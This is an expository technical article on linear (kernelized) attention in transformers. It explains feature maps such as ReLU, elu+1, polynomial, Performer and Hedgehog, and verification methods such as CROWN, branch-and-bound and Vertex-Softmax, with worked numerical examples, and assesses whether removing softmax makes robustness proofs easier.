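# Linear and kernelized attention in transformers and their limited gain for formal verification

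## Attention, its linear form, and what a verifier must prove

A transformer is a neural network that represents each item in a sequence, such as each word or word-piece (token) of a text, as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Most large language models are transformers. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. For each token, it assigns a weight to every token it may draw on and returns a weighted average of the information those tokens hold. The standard version, softmax attention, uses exponentials divided by their sum as weights. Linear attention, also known as kernelized attention, computes the weights as products of feature vectors, which lets a model add up information from all the tokens it has processed in a fixed-size memory.

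Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output has some property for every input in a given set. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs, so it can miss the ones an attacker would search for. Researchers can verify plain feed-forward networks of moderate size, but transformers have mostly been too difficult, and the softmax is often blamed. Linear attention has no softmax, so it looks like a natural way to make transformers easier to verify.

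### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer together with the form of attention that is still standard. One unit of it, a head, has three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them yields a query q, a key k and a value v. To compute the output at one position, the head takes that position's query and forms its inner product with each key k_j, which is the score of key j. The exponential of the score is the attention weight of that key. The sum of the weights over all keys is the normalizer, and the output is the weighted sum of the values divided by it:

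o = Σ_j exp(q·k_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by √d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors, because they suspect that large scores push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. The formula leaves this factor out because scaling the query by 1/√d has the same effect.

Suppose the query is (1, 2), the two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their values are the numbers 10 and 0. The scores are then 1 and 2, their exponentials are 2.72 and 7.39, and the normalizer is 10.11. Dividing by the normalizer gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and an output of about 2.7. A gap of 1 between the scores gives the second key almost three times the weight of the first. With a gap of 5, the second key would get over 99 per cent of the weight, and the head would in effect copy that key's value.

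For a sequence of N tokens, the head compares every query with every key, so it computes N² scores. A model that generates text one token at a time must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to process the next query.

### Linear attention

Nothing in this scheme depends on the exponential in particular. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, point out that any nonnegative function of a query and a key can supply the weights. (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise treats the weight function as a replaceable part of the head; theorists sometimes put in "hard" attention, where the highest-scoring key takes all the weight.) Their choice, and the origin of linear attention as the term is now used, was an inner product of feature vectors, φ(q)·φ(k), where the feature map φ turns a query or key into a vector with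 nonnegative entries. For the query at position i the output becomes

o_i = Σ_j (φ(q_i)·φ(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j φ(q_i)·φ(k_j)

The factor φ(q_i) is the same in every term, so it can move out of both sums:

o_i = φ(q_i)ᵀ [Σ_j φ(k_j) v_jᵀ] / φ(q_i)ᵀ [Σ_j φ(k_j)]

The brackets no longer contain the query, so a program can compute their contents once and reuse them for every position. If we stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V and ignore the normalizer, the parallel form of this step is (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V = φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV). The left side builds an N-by-N table of weights, while the right side builds a table whose size depends only on the lengths of the feature and value vectors.

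This step cannot be done exactly with the exponential because, as Katharopoulos and colleagues note, the feature map that would reproduce exp(q·k) has infinitely many dimensions. So linear attention is a different function from softmax attention, and a network that uses it needs its own training. A proof about such a network does not apply to the softmax network it replaces.

Katharopoulos and colleagues used the feature map elu(x) + 1, applied to each coordinate, which equals x + 1 for positive x and eˣ for negative x. In the two-key example, the query becomes (2, 3) and the keys become (2, 1) and (1, 2). The weights are 2·2 + 3·1 = 7 and 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, the normalizer is 15, and the output is 70/15, or about 4.7, compared with 2.7 for softmax. The scores are the same as before, but the two weights are now nearly equal.

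When a model generates text, a position may draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The sums in the brackets then run up to the current token t, and each new token adds one term to them. That gives the recurrent form:

S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ

z_t = z_(t−1) + φ(k_t)

o_t = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t / φ(q_t)ᵀ z_t

The matrix S is the recurrent state. The vector z accumulates the keys alone, and its inner product with the query's feature vector is the normalizer. In the example, S after both tokens is (2, 1)·10 + (1, 2)·0 = (20, 10) and z is (3, 3). Their inner products with the query (2, 3) are again 70 and 15. The parallel and recurrent forms compute the same output in a different order. Later designs change the update rule. Some multiply the old state by a gate that shrinks it before each write, and others use the delta rule, which corrects what the state already stores for the current key (Lindqvist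 and Orvieto, 2026, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*).

In theory, linear attention's computation grows with N instead of N², and its memory for past tokens stays constant. In a head of the size that Vaswani and colleagues used, with keys and values of 64 numbers each, a softmax model stores 128 numbers per past token. A linear model whose feature map keeps the dimension at 64 stores 4,160 numbers in total, which is less from the thirty-third token on. In practice, the speed-up depends a good deal on the comparison. The linear model of Katharopoulos and colleagues generated small colour images pixel by pixel about 4,460 times as fast as a softmax transformer that recomputed all keys and values at each step, but only a little over 50 times as fast as one that stored them. When generating one image at a time, its advantage over the transformer that stored them fell to a factor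 of 1.6 on a CPU and 1.14 on a GPU. Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed linear attention to improve speed and memory use, not to aid verification.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have on the whole set. For classifiers, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state it through a margin. Let f_k(x) be the score that the network gives to class k on input x, and let y be the correct class of some nominal input x_0. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

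μ(x) = min over k ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_k(x)]

The allowed inputs usually form a small ball around x_0, such as all inputs that differ from x_0 by at most ε in each coordinate. The network is provably robust at x_0 if and only if the smallest value of μ on the ball is positive. The same formulation covers any other property that can be expressed as a quantity staying above zero.

Text needs a small adjustment because words are discrete. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first verification method for transformers. They let the vectors of a few chosen words vary within balls, keep the rest of the sentence fixed, and check whether a sentiment classifier's prediction stays the same. The vectors in a ball need not correspond to actual words, so the proof also covers inputs that no user could type.

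Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete even for feed-forward networks built from ReLUs (the function max(0, x)), which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Most verifiers therefore look for a lower bound on the margin. They replace each difficult operation with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains everything the operation can do and perhaps more. If the margin is positive under the relaxation, it is also positive for the real network. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because it may come from a true counterexample or only from a loose relaxation.

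### Interval bounds and linear bounds

The relaxation that requires the least computation bounds each quantity with an interval and passes the intervals through the network one operation at a time. Take a toy network with one ReLU and margin μ(x) = 0.1 + max(0, x) − 0.75x, for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. In interval arithmetic, max(0, x) is at least 0 and −0.75x is at least −0.75, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.65. The proof fails because interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same x and reach their minima at different inputs.

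Linear bound propagation keeps that record. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN first finds a range [l, u] for the input of each activation function, then picks two straight lines, one that stays above the function on that range and one that stays below. To get a lower bound on the margin, it works backward from the output layer by layer, replacing each activation with its lower line where the activation's coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. At the input, this leaves one linear function of x that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at x_0 minus ε times a norm of its coefficients, so computing it doesn't require an optimization solver.

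If l is at least 0, the ReLU equals x, and if u is at most 0, it equals 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. If the range straddles zero, the ReLU is unstable. The upper line then joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is ax for some slope a between 0 and 1. In the example, CROWN's rule picks a = 1, so the margin is at least 0.1 + x − 0.75x = 0.1 + 0.25x, which is −0.15 at worst. This bound is much better than −0.65 but still does not give a proof. Newer verifiers treat a as a parameter to optimize, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. In the example, a slope of 0.75 would give a lower bound of exactly 0.1. In deep networks with many unstable ReLUs, some slack usually remains even at the best slopes.

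Accepting the slack makes verification faster. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. Reluplex, an exact method of the time, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs.

### Branch-and-bound and completeness

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem. In the example, it can split the range at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, max(0, x) equals x, so the margin is 0.1 + 0.25x, which is at least 0.1. For x ≤ 0, max(0, x) equals 0, so the margin is 0.1 − 0.75x, which is also at least 0.1. The property holds on both parts, so it holds on the whole range.

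Branch-and-bound turns this into a loop. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives the usual rules. If the lower bound on a region is positive, the region is finished. If the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, it has a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it splits the region and bounds each part. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this loop that differ in how they compute bounds and where they split. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the simplest version, which uses interval arithmetic and cuts the input range in half each time. This works for a handful of inputs but is impractical for thousands, so verifiers for ReLU networks split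 on the sign of a neuron instead.

A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Both must be sound, meaning that any proof they return is correct. CROWN alone is incomplete. It can be part of a complete method when combined with branch-and-bound, but *Fast and Complete* (2020) points out that splitting every ReLU is not enough to guarantee completeness. Some combinations of signs of ReLU inputs are contradictory, so no network input produces them, and a bounding method that cannot detect this may report a negative bound for an empty region.

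### What a ReLU allows and attention does not

Completeness comes fairly naturally to ReLU networks because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Fix the sign of every ReLU's input and the whole network becomes linear. The number of sign patterns is finite, if enormous, so a search through them must end. One can also hand the choice to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which optimizes linear functions under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. For y = max(0, x) with l < 0 < u, a variable b that is either 0 or 1 and four inequalities are enough:

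y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ x − l(1 − b)

They force y = x when b = 1 and y = 0 when b = 0, so the encoding is exact.

Attention can't be divided into a finite number of linear pieces. When the input varies, the query and keys vary with it, so each score is a sum of products of two varying numbers. The head then exponentiates the scores, divides each exponential by their sum, and multiplies the resulting weights by the values. The sum and the values also vary. A piecewise-linear encoding can't exactly represent even one product xy, because along the line x = y it equals x², which is curved everywhere. Shi and colleagues call the multiplication or division of two quantities that both depend on the perturbed input cross-nonlinearity, and they consider self-attention the most challenging part of a transformer to verify. They also point out that each output position depends on all input positions,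 which creates many more dependencies to track than in a network that reads one token at a time.

Verifiers can still use bounds and branch-and-bound on curved operations. CROWN does not require piecewise linear activation functions. Zhang and colleagues applied it to smooth ones such as tanh for about 20 per cent more computing time than ReLU, and Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for products and quotients. The branch-and-bound loop in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also applies to networks that are not piecewise linear, and it stops once the upper and lower bounds on the minimum agree to within a chosen tolerance. But while a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, a curved operation only becomes less curved on each part, and the number of parts a proof needs grows as the true margin gets closer to zero.

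### Four premises

Linear attention would make transformers easier to verify only if four premises each hold at least in part.

1. The softmax is the main obstacle. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) puts it bluntly: "Transformers remain stubbornly harder—and softmax attention is the reason." *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) agrees that the verification of transformers is at a very early stage, but it describes a self-attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax, which leaves open how much of the trouble belongs to each.

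2. Linear attention removes that obstacle. The exponential of the score certainly disappears from the formula. The premise needs more than this, because the feature map has to be free of comparable difficulties, and the weights still pass through a division by the normalizer.

3. What remains is easier to bound or to encode. For an incomplete verifier, "easier" would mean tighter bounds for the same computing time. For a complete one it would mean fewer splits, or constraints that an existing solver accepts without approximation. The recurrent form might help as well, since its state has a fixed size however long the input is.

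4. The model stays good enough to be worth verifying. Katharopoulos and colleagues came close to softmax attention on images, but in speech recognition their model got 8.1 per cent of phonemes wrong against 5.1 per cent. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that linear forms typically lag in accuracy on downstream tasks, and Lindqvist and Orvieto find the deficit concentrated in associative recall, the retrieval of something from earlier in the text when a matching cue appears.

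## Feature maps and the functions they leave behind

The feature map φ determines whether linear attention contains exponentials, and a verifier has to bound or encode φ for every query and key that can vary. Designers choose feature maps for nonnegative weights, stable training and often a close imitation of softmax attention, rather than for ease of verification. Most of these maps are piecewise linear, polynomial or exponential. The difference matters for exact methods because a general decision procedure exists for polynomial constraints over the real numbers, but no one has proved that one exists for constraints that also include the exponential.

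The same example works for all of the maps, with the query (1, −1) and the keys A = (1, −1) and B = (1, 1). The keys' scores are 2 and 0, so softmax gives A 88 per cent of the weight and B 12 per cent.

### ReLU and elu(x) + 1

The simplest map with nonnegative features applies a ReLU to each coordinate, φ(x) = max(0, x). A solver can encode each feature exactly, using one binary variable and four inequalities, as for a ReLU neuron. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs* (2021), which converts trained softmax transformers into linear ones, adds a small learned layer before the ReLU, φ(x) = max(0, Wx + b). W and b are fixed after training, so this map is also piecewise linear. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, also list ReLU(x) + ε, where the small constant ε keeps every feature, and therefore the normalizer, above zero.

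In the example, the ReLU sets every −1 to 0. The query and key A both become (1, 0), and key B stays (1, 1). Both keys then get a weight of 1, although A matches the query much better.

Katharopoulos and colleagues preferred elu(x) + 1 because the gradient of a ReLU is zero for negative x. Their map replaces the flat piece with eˣ, so even after splitting at zero, a verifier still has to handle a curve on the negative side. This curve is mild, since eˣ stays between 0 and 1 there. In the example, A gets a weight of 4.14 and B gets 4.74, even though B is the worse match.

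*Norm×Direction* (2025) connects the overly even weights of linear attention to the length of the query. In softmax attention, a longer query sharpens the weights. Doubling the query in the example raises A's share from 88 to 98 per cent. In linear attention, the length of φ(q) appears in both the numerator and the normalizer, so it cancels. With a plain ReLU, φ(2q) = 2φ(q), so a longer query changes only the length of φ(q) and cannot sharpen the weights. With an exponential map, a longer query also changes the direction of φ(q), so some sharpening remains possible.

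### Polynomial features

*GatedFWA* (2025) constructs the infinite feature map of the exponential from the series exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + (q·k)³/6 + …, in which each power (q·k)ⁿ is the inner product of two vectors that list all products of n coordinates. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* uses the same series to rewrite softmax attention as a recurrence. Stopping after the square gives a finite map, where d is the number of coordinates and s is the score q·k:

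φ(x) = (1, x_1, …, x_d, x_1x_1/√2, x_1x_2/√2, …, x_dx_d/√2)

φ(q)·φ(k) = 1 + s + s²/2

This map contains no exponential, and its weights never fall below 1/2, because 1 + s + s²/2 equals ((1 + s)² + 1)/2. In the example, the weights are 5 and 1, so A receives 83 per cent of the total, close to its softmax share.

The polynomial imitates softmax attention only over a limited range of scores. It reaches its minimum at s = −1 and rises again below that, so a key with a score of −3 gets a weight of 2.5, compared with 0.05 in softmax attention. *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores in a trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, stay in the range where the polynomial rises with the score.

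The larger problem is the map's size, which is 1 + 64 + 4,096 = 4,161 features for keys of 64 numbers. With values of 64 numbers, the recurrent state and its normalizer vector hold about 270,000 numbers, compared with 4,160 for a map that keeps the dimension at 64. Katharopoulos and colleagues estimate that degree-two features save computation only when the sequence is longer than the square of the key dimension, here 4,096 tokens.

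Ghriss and Chakraborty keep only the square. They scale queries and keys to length 1 and use the products of pairs of coordinates as features, so the weight is (q·k)². In the example, A gets all the weight. Squaring removes the sign of q·k, so a key that points directly away from the query gets as much weight as one that points in the same direction.

The feature map can also be the identity, φ(x) = x, as in the simplified equations Lindqvist and Orvieto use to introduce recent gated and delta-rule models. The weight is then the score itself. Because the weight can be negative and the normalizer can be zero, this form has to omit the division. If the queries, keys and values are linear in the token vectors, the output of such a head without a gate or delta rule is a cubic polynomial in the token vectors.

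### Random features that estimate the exponential

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, tried to keep the exponential weights themselves. Their model, the Performer, draws m random vectors ω_1, …, ω_m from a standard Gaussian distribution and computes one feature from each:

φ_i(x) = exp(ω_i·x − ‖x‖²/2) / √m

Averaged over the random draws, φ(q)·φ(k) equals exp(q·k). *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026), which still uses these features, gives a short proof. It starts from the fact that exp(ω·z) has mean exp(‖z‖²/2) when ω is Gaussian. If z = q + k, then ‖z‖²/2 = ‖q‖²/2 + ‖k‖²/2 + q·k, and the terms −‖q‖²/2 and −‖k‖²/2 in the feature maps cancel everything except q·k.

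Sine and cosine features give an estimate with the same mean, but they can be negative. Choromanski and colleagues found that this could make the normalizers negative, and that training either failed or produced a worse model.

A model uses one draw of the ω_i at a time, though, and a single draw can be far from the average. It follows from the error formulas of Choromanski and colleagues that, for independent draws, the mean squared error divided by the square of the true weight is

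(exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1) / m

A typical relative error of 10 per cent requires about 298,000 features for key A, where ‖q + k‖² is 8, and about 5,400 for key B, where it is 4. If the lengths of q and k are fixed, ‖q + k‖² grows with the score, so the relative error is largest for the keys to which softmax gives the most weight.

Several methods reduce this variance. Choromanski and colleagues make the ω_i orthogonal and redraw them periodically during training. On the larger of their two text datasets, the Performer matched the softmax transformer only when the ω_i were redrawn. *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs* nevertheless reports that language-model training diverged with Performer features. Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FAVOR#*, added adjustable parameters to the features and reduced the variance by factors of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) or more.

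In *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers*, Farzam, Mobahi and colleagues (2026) observe that queries and keys in trained models vary more in some directions than in others, while the Performer samples all directions equally. Their DARKFormer learns a covariance matrix Σ for drawing the ω_i, so it estimates the weight exp(qᵀΣk). In a Gemma language model with 2 billion parameters, DARKFormer came closer to the accuracy of softmax attention than Performer features did. The Performer version closed much of the gap after many more training steps, apparently because the rest of the network adapted to it. The gap persisted when Farzam and colleagues trained only the query, key and value matrices (and Σ in DARKFormer).

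None of these improvements removes the exponential. A verifier can treat the ω_i as constants if the model stops redrawing them after training, but each feature is still an exponential with a squared term in its exponent. The approximation is also too inaccurate to use in a trained transformer without retraining. When Choromanski and colleagues copied a trained transformer's weights into a Performer, the accuracy started at 0.07 and recovered only with further training. They explain that small errors in attention can grow as they pass through the layers.

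### Hedgehog

Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues identified two properties that earlier linear attention lacked. Softmax weights are "spiky", meaning they have low entropy and concentrate on a few keys. They are also monotone, so a key's weight rises with its score. In the example, the weights from elu(x) + 1 have neither property. Monotonicity matters most when someone converts a trained transformer, because without it, a training update that raises a score to increase the weight may lower the weight instead.

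Their own map, Hedgehog, is a small learned layer followed by exponentials, with a separate layer for each head:

φ(x) = (exp(Wx + b), exp(−Wx − b))

The second half preserves information from negative coordinates, which a ReLU discards. To convert a trained transformer, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues first freeze its weights and train only the feature maps. They use a cross-entropy loss to match each head's linear attention weights to the softmax weights that the head computes from the same queries and keys. They then train the whole network on its task. W starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so one can compute the example before training.

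| Map | Weights of A and B | Share of A | Functions in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, for comparison | 7.39 and 1 | 88% | exponential of each score |
| ReLU | 1 and 1 | 50% | piecewise linear |
| elu(x) + 1 | 4.14 and 4.74 | 47% | linear above zero, exponential below |
| Taylor, degree 2 | 5 and 1 | 83% | polynomial |
| Hedgehog before training | 15.05 and 9.52 | 61% | exponential |

For numerical stability, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues also tried dividing the exponential features by their sum, which is a softmax over the features of one token instead of over the keys. *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) includes the same kind of map, along with a version of the Performer's features with learned ω_i.

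### SiLU and length normalization

DeltaNet, a model built on the delta rule, uses another curved function. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) gives its keys as

k = SiLU(W_K x) / ‖SiLU(W_K x)‖, where SiLU(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

and its queries in the same form. SiLU looks like a rounded ReLU that dips slightly below zero, so the product of a query and a key can be negative. The paper reports that it works better than elu(x) + 1. Scaling keys to length 1 also has a purpose in the delta rule: at full strength, an update erases what the state holds in the direction of the current key and leaves the other directions alone.

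*Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) describes this scaling as standard in linear transformers, and Ghriss and Chakraborty note it in Gated DeltaNet. A verifier must therefore handle a sum of squares, a square root and a division for every query and key, in addition to the exponential inside SiLU.

### More exponentials on short inputs

A Hedgehog head exponentiates before multiplying queries by keys rather than after, but it still divides by the normalizer and multiplies by the values. The new order helps somewhat because each exponential acts on a linear function of one query or key, which a verifier can usually bound more tightly than a score, which is a sum of products.

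However, the number of exponentials can go up. A softmax head without a causal mask computes N² of them for N tokens. With 64-dimensional keys, Hedgehog has 128 features for each query and each key, so it computes 256N. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is 5,120 exponentials instead of 400. Hedgehog needs fewer only when the input is longer than 256 tokens.

### Imitating softmax without the exponential

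The maps so far suggest a trade-off between imitating softmax well, which takes an exponential, and being easy to encode. The experiments of Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues only partly support this. They replaced the attention in a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then trained the model further. The original model scored 58.8 on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The modified model scored 39.5 with ReLU features, 28.1 with elu(x) + 1 and 59.2 with Hedgehog.

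But the Performer's exponential features did worst, at 24.7. A fixed map exp(2x), which is spiky but not monotone, reached 50.0, although it was sharp enough to solve a synthetic recall task. The degree-two polynomial reached 58.4 without an exponential, by using thousands of features instead. An exponential is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a good imitation.

Training a feature map to imitate softmax weights also helps. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues trained the ReLU map max(0, Wx + b) this way, as they had Hedgehog. On the grammar data, its divergence from the softmax weights (zero is a perfect match) was 0.191, compared with 0.172 for Hedgehog and 1.223 for elu(x) + 1. On three other language tasks not used in this training, the ReLU map's divergence was about 1.7 to 1.8 times Hedgehog's. After full conversion on eight tasks, the ReLU map kept an average of 88.9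 per cent of BERT's performance without imitation training and 93.5 per cent with it, while Hedgehog kept 99.3 per cent.

A piecewise-linear map can therefore come fairly close on average, but it does much worse on some tasks. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the imitation-trained ReLU map scored 56.3 and Hedgehog 69.3. The difference was smaller for an image classifier, where the two reached 77.0 and 79.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.3 for the original. In a summarization test with the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2, a ReLU map without imitation training scored 2.8 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 47.4 for Hedgehog and 51.1 for softmax attention. Because the ReLU and Hedgehog versions differed in both map and training, this test does not show how much of the gap the ReLU caused.

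Softmax may not always be the right target, either. *Flexformer* (2026) argues that it is not optimal in many settings and that a model should learn its weight function from data. *LUNA* (2025) also makes the feature map learnable. Choromanski and colleagues had already found that, in 36-layer models of protein sequences, ReLU features reached higher accuracy than exact softmax attention or its random-feature approximation. A designer who wants a verifiable model for such a task could use the piecewise-linear ReLU map without losing accuracy, though the verifier would still have to handle the products of query and key features.

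## How much of the difficulty of verifying attention comes from the softmax

A verifier usually bounds an attention head's scores, then works out which weights the softmax can produce from scores in those ranges, and then combines the weights with bounds on the values. Linear attention removes the softmax step, so the first premise depends on how much precision verifiers lose there. Taken alone, the softmax step can be solved exactly by sorting.

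### The exact worst case over a box of scores

Suppose a verifier knows only that the score s_j of each of n keys lies in an interval [l_j, u_j], and that the keys have fixed values v_j. Each v_j is a single number, such as the key's contribution to a classifier's margin. The largest possible output is then

max Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j), where l_j ≤ s_j ≤ u_j for every j

*Vertex-Softmax* proves that some choice of scores, each at one end of its interval, reaches this maximum. There are 2ⁿ such choices, but only n + 1 of them need checking. The solver sorts the keys by value. Then, for every m from 0 to n, it sets the scores of the top m keys to their upper ends and the rest to their lower ends. The running time grows as n log n, and sorting takes most of it. The same method finds the smallest output if the signs of the values are reversed.

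The proof begins by replacing each exponential with a weight, w_j = exp(s_j). Because the exponential always increases, w_j can take exactly the values between exp(l_j) and exp(u_j), and the output becomes Σ w_j v_j / Σ w_j. If only one weight w_i changes, the output has the form (v_i w_i + A) / (w_i + D), where A and D are constants. Its derivative is

(v_i D − A) / (w_i + D)²

The sign of this derivative does not depend on w_i, so the output only rises, only falls or stays constant as w_i increases across its interval. Moving w_i to at least one end of the interval therefore does not lower the output. Repeating this for every key leads to a corner of the box where the output is at least as high as at the starting point.

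To see why sorting finds the right corner, let M be the largest output. Then Σ w_j (v_j − M) is at most zero for all allowed weights and exactly zero at the maximum. The sum is largest when each key with a value above M has its weight at the upper end of its range and each key with a value below M has its weight at the lower end.

Suppose three keys have values 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a weight between 1 and 2, which corresponds to a score between 0 and 0.69. With all weights at 1, the output is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Raising only the first weight to 2 gives the maximum output, 2.5/4 = 0.625. Raising the first two gives 3/5 = 0.6, and raising all three gives 0.5 again.

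A verifier that bounds each normalized weight separately gets a looser bound. It computes a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for each weight, so its upper bound on the output is 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.75. Adding the constraint that the normalized weights sum to 1 lowers this bound only to 0.65.

No sound method that uses only these intervals and values can prove an upper bound below 0.625, because some scores within the intervals produce that output. A tighter bound needs information that the intervals leave out. For example, the scores may be unable to reach their worst values together because they all depend on the same query, or a key's value may fall whenever its score rises.

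### The same problem in linear attention

*Vertex-Softmax* does not discuss linear attention, but the first step of its proof settles what linear attention would gain here. Once w_j has replaced exp(s_j), the problem contains no exponentials. What remains is to maximize

Σ_j w_j v_j / Σ_j w_j, where L_j ≤ w_j ≤ U_j for every j

In linear attention, w_j is φ(q)·φ(k_j). Given an interval for each weight, a verifier must solve the same maximization, and the same sort works, provided that the weights are nonnegative and cannot all be zero. In the example, the answer is 0.625 whether the interval from 1 to 2 comes from an exponential or from a feature product. At this step, with linear attention, the verifier avoids computing 2n exponentials for the ends of the intervals, but the result is no more precise.

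This remains true when the values vary. Because softmax weights are nonnegative, a verifier can replace each value with its upper bound and still get a valid upper bound on the output. The same substitution works for linear attention with a nonnegative feature map. It fails for models such as DeltaNet, whose weights can be negative, because raising a value with a negative weight lowers the output.

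The exponential can still do harm earlier by widening the weight intervals. If a score can vary by 1, its exponential can vary by a factor of 2.7, and if the score can vary by 6, by a factor of about 400. A feature map whose weights change slowly would give the verifier a smaller range of outputs to consider. However, this advantage comes from flat weights, and a softmax head with small scores has it too. Flat weights are also the weakness that Hedgehog was designed to correct. Removing the exponential does not guarantee narrow intervals either. With ReLU features, a weight can fall to zero, so the ratio between its upper and lower bounds has no limit.

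Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, a single-author preprint, extends the exact solution to keys and values that vary together, as long as the query stays fixed and each token varies independently. The output of a softmax head can reach a level λ exactly when some allowed input makes

Σ_j exp(s_j) (v_j − λ)

at least zero. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximize the terms separately and add up the results. It then searches for the λ at which the total is zero, and this λ is the exact worst case. For boxes and ellipsoids of tokens, the method runs in polynomial time, and it took a median of 0.13 seconds per case on heads of the language model GPT-2. The softmax stays in place throughout. The sum splits in the same way for linear attention, with φ(q)·φ(k_j) in place of the exponential.

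The problem becomes much harder when the query varies too. Ataei proves that this case is NP-hard over boxes, even with two tokens, and attributes the hardness to the product of query and key rather than the softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* also singles out these products, arguing that they appear throughout attention and strongly affect verification results.

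### What loose softmax bounds cost

Verifiers did not use the exact solution for several years, and many proofs failed because their bounds were looser. The first transformer verifiers split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, put straight lines above and below each curve, and combined the lines. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how loose the combined bounds can be.

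If two keys' scores differ by at most 2, neither key's normalized weight exceeds 0.88. When the scores are equal, each weight is 0.5, but the combined linear bounds give an upper bound of 0.91. This is looser than using the constant 0.88 for all scores.

Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds for the softmax as a whole. One still splits the softmax into a sum and a reciprocal but uses straight lines in place of curves only where it must, which gives 0.79 in this example. Another bounds the logarithm of the weight first and gives 0.67. CROWN accepts only linear bounds, so they gave it the tangent plane to each curved bound at the midpoint of the score range. This introduces a straight-line approximation once, at the end, instead of at every step.

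Wei and colleagues tested their new bounds on three small attention networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 5/256 of its full range, the best of the new bounds raised the share of images proved robust from 30.0 to 71.6 per cent on the medium-sized network, and from 13.0 to 41.2 per cent on the largest. On a transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the gain never exceeded 2.2 percentage points and was zero at the two smallest perturbations. They left tight convex bounds for products to future work.

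*Vertex-Softmax* goes further by putting the exact solution inside CROWN, which gives a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. CROWN computes intervals for the scores and bounds for the values, and the sorting method then handles the softmax for each query. The first tests used one-layer attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with image patches as tokens. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3 per cent of correctly classified images with 16 tokens, and Vertex-CROWN for 77.8 per cent. With 49 tokens, the rates were 46.5 and 92.5 per cent.

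The improvement was smaller on harder problems. With all ten digits and a pixel change of 0.02, certification rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent. Another test used a full transformer block, with a feed-forward network after the attention layer, to classify images of clothing. The network classified 70.8 per cent of the images correctly, and certification rose from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent of all images. For this block, the verifier used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class.

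A comparison with stronger methods uses α-CROWN, which is CROWN with optimized slopes, and a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per case. The table shows the percentage of cases that each method certified, where ε is the largest allowed change to each input coordinate.

| Attention block | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 keys, dimension 16, ε = 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
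| 4 keys, dimension 32, ε = 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
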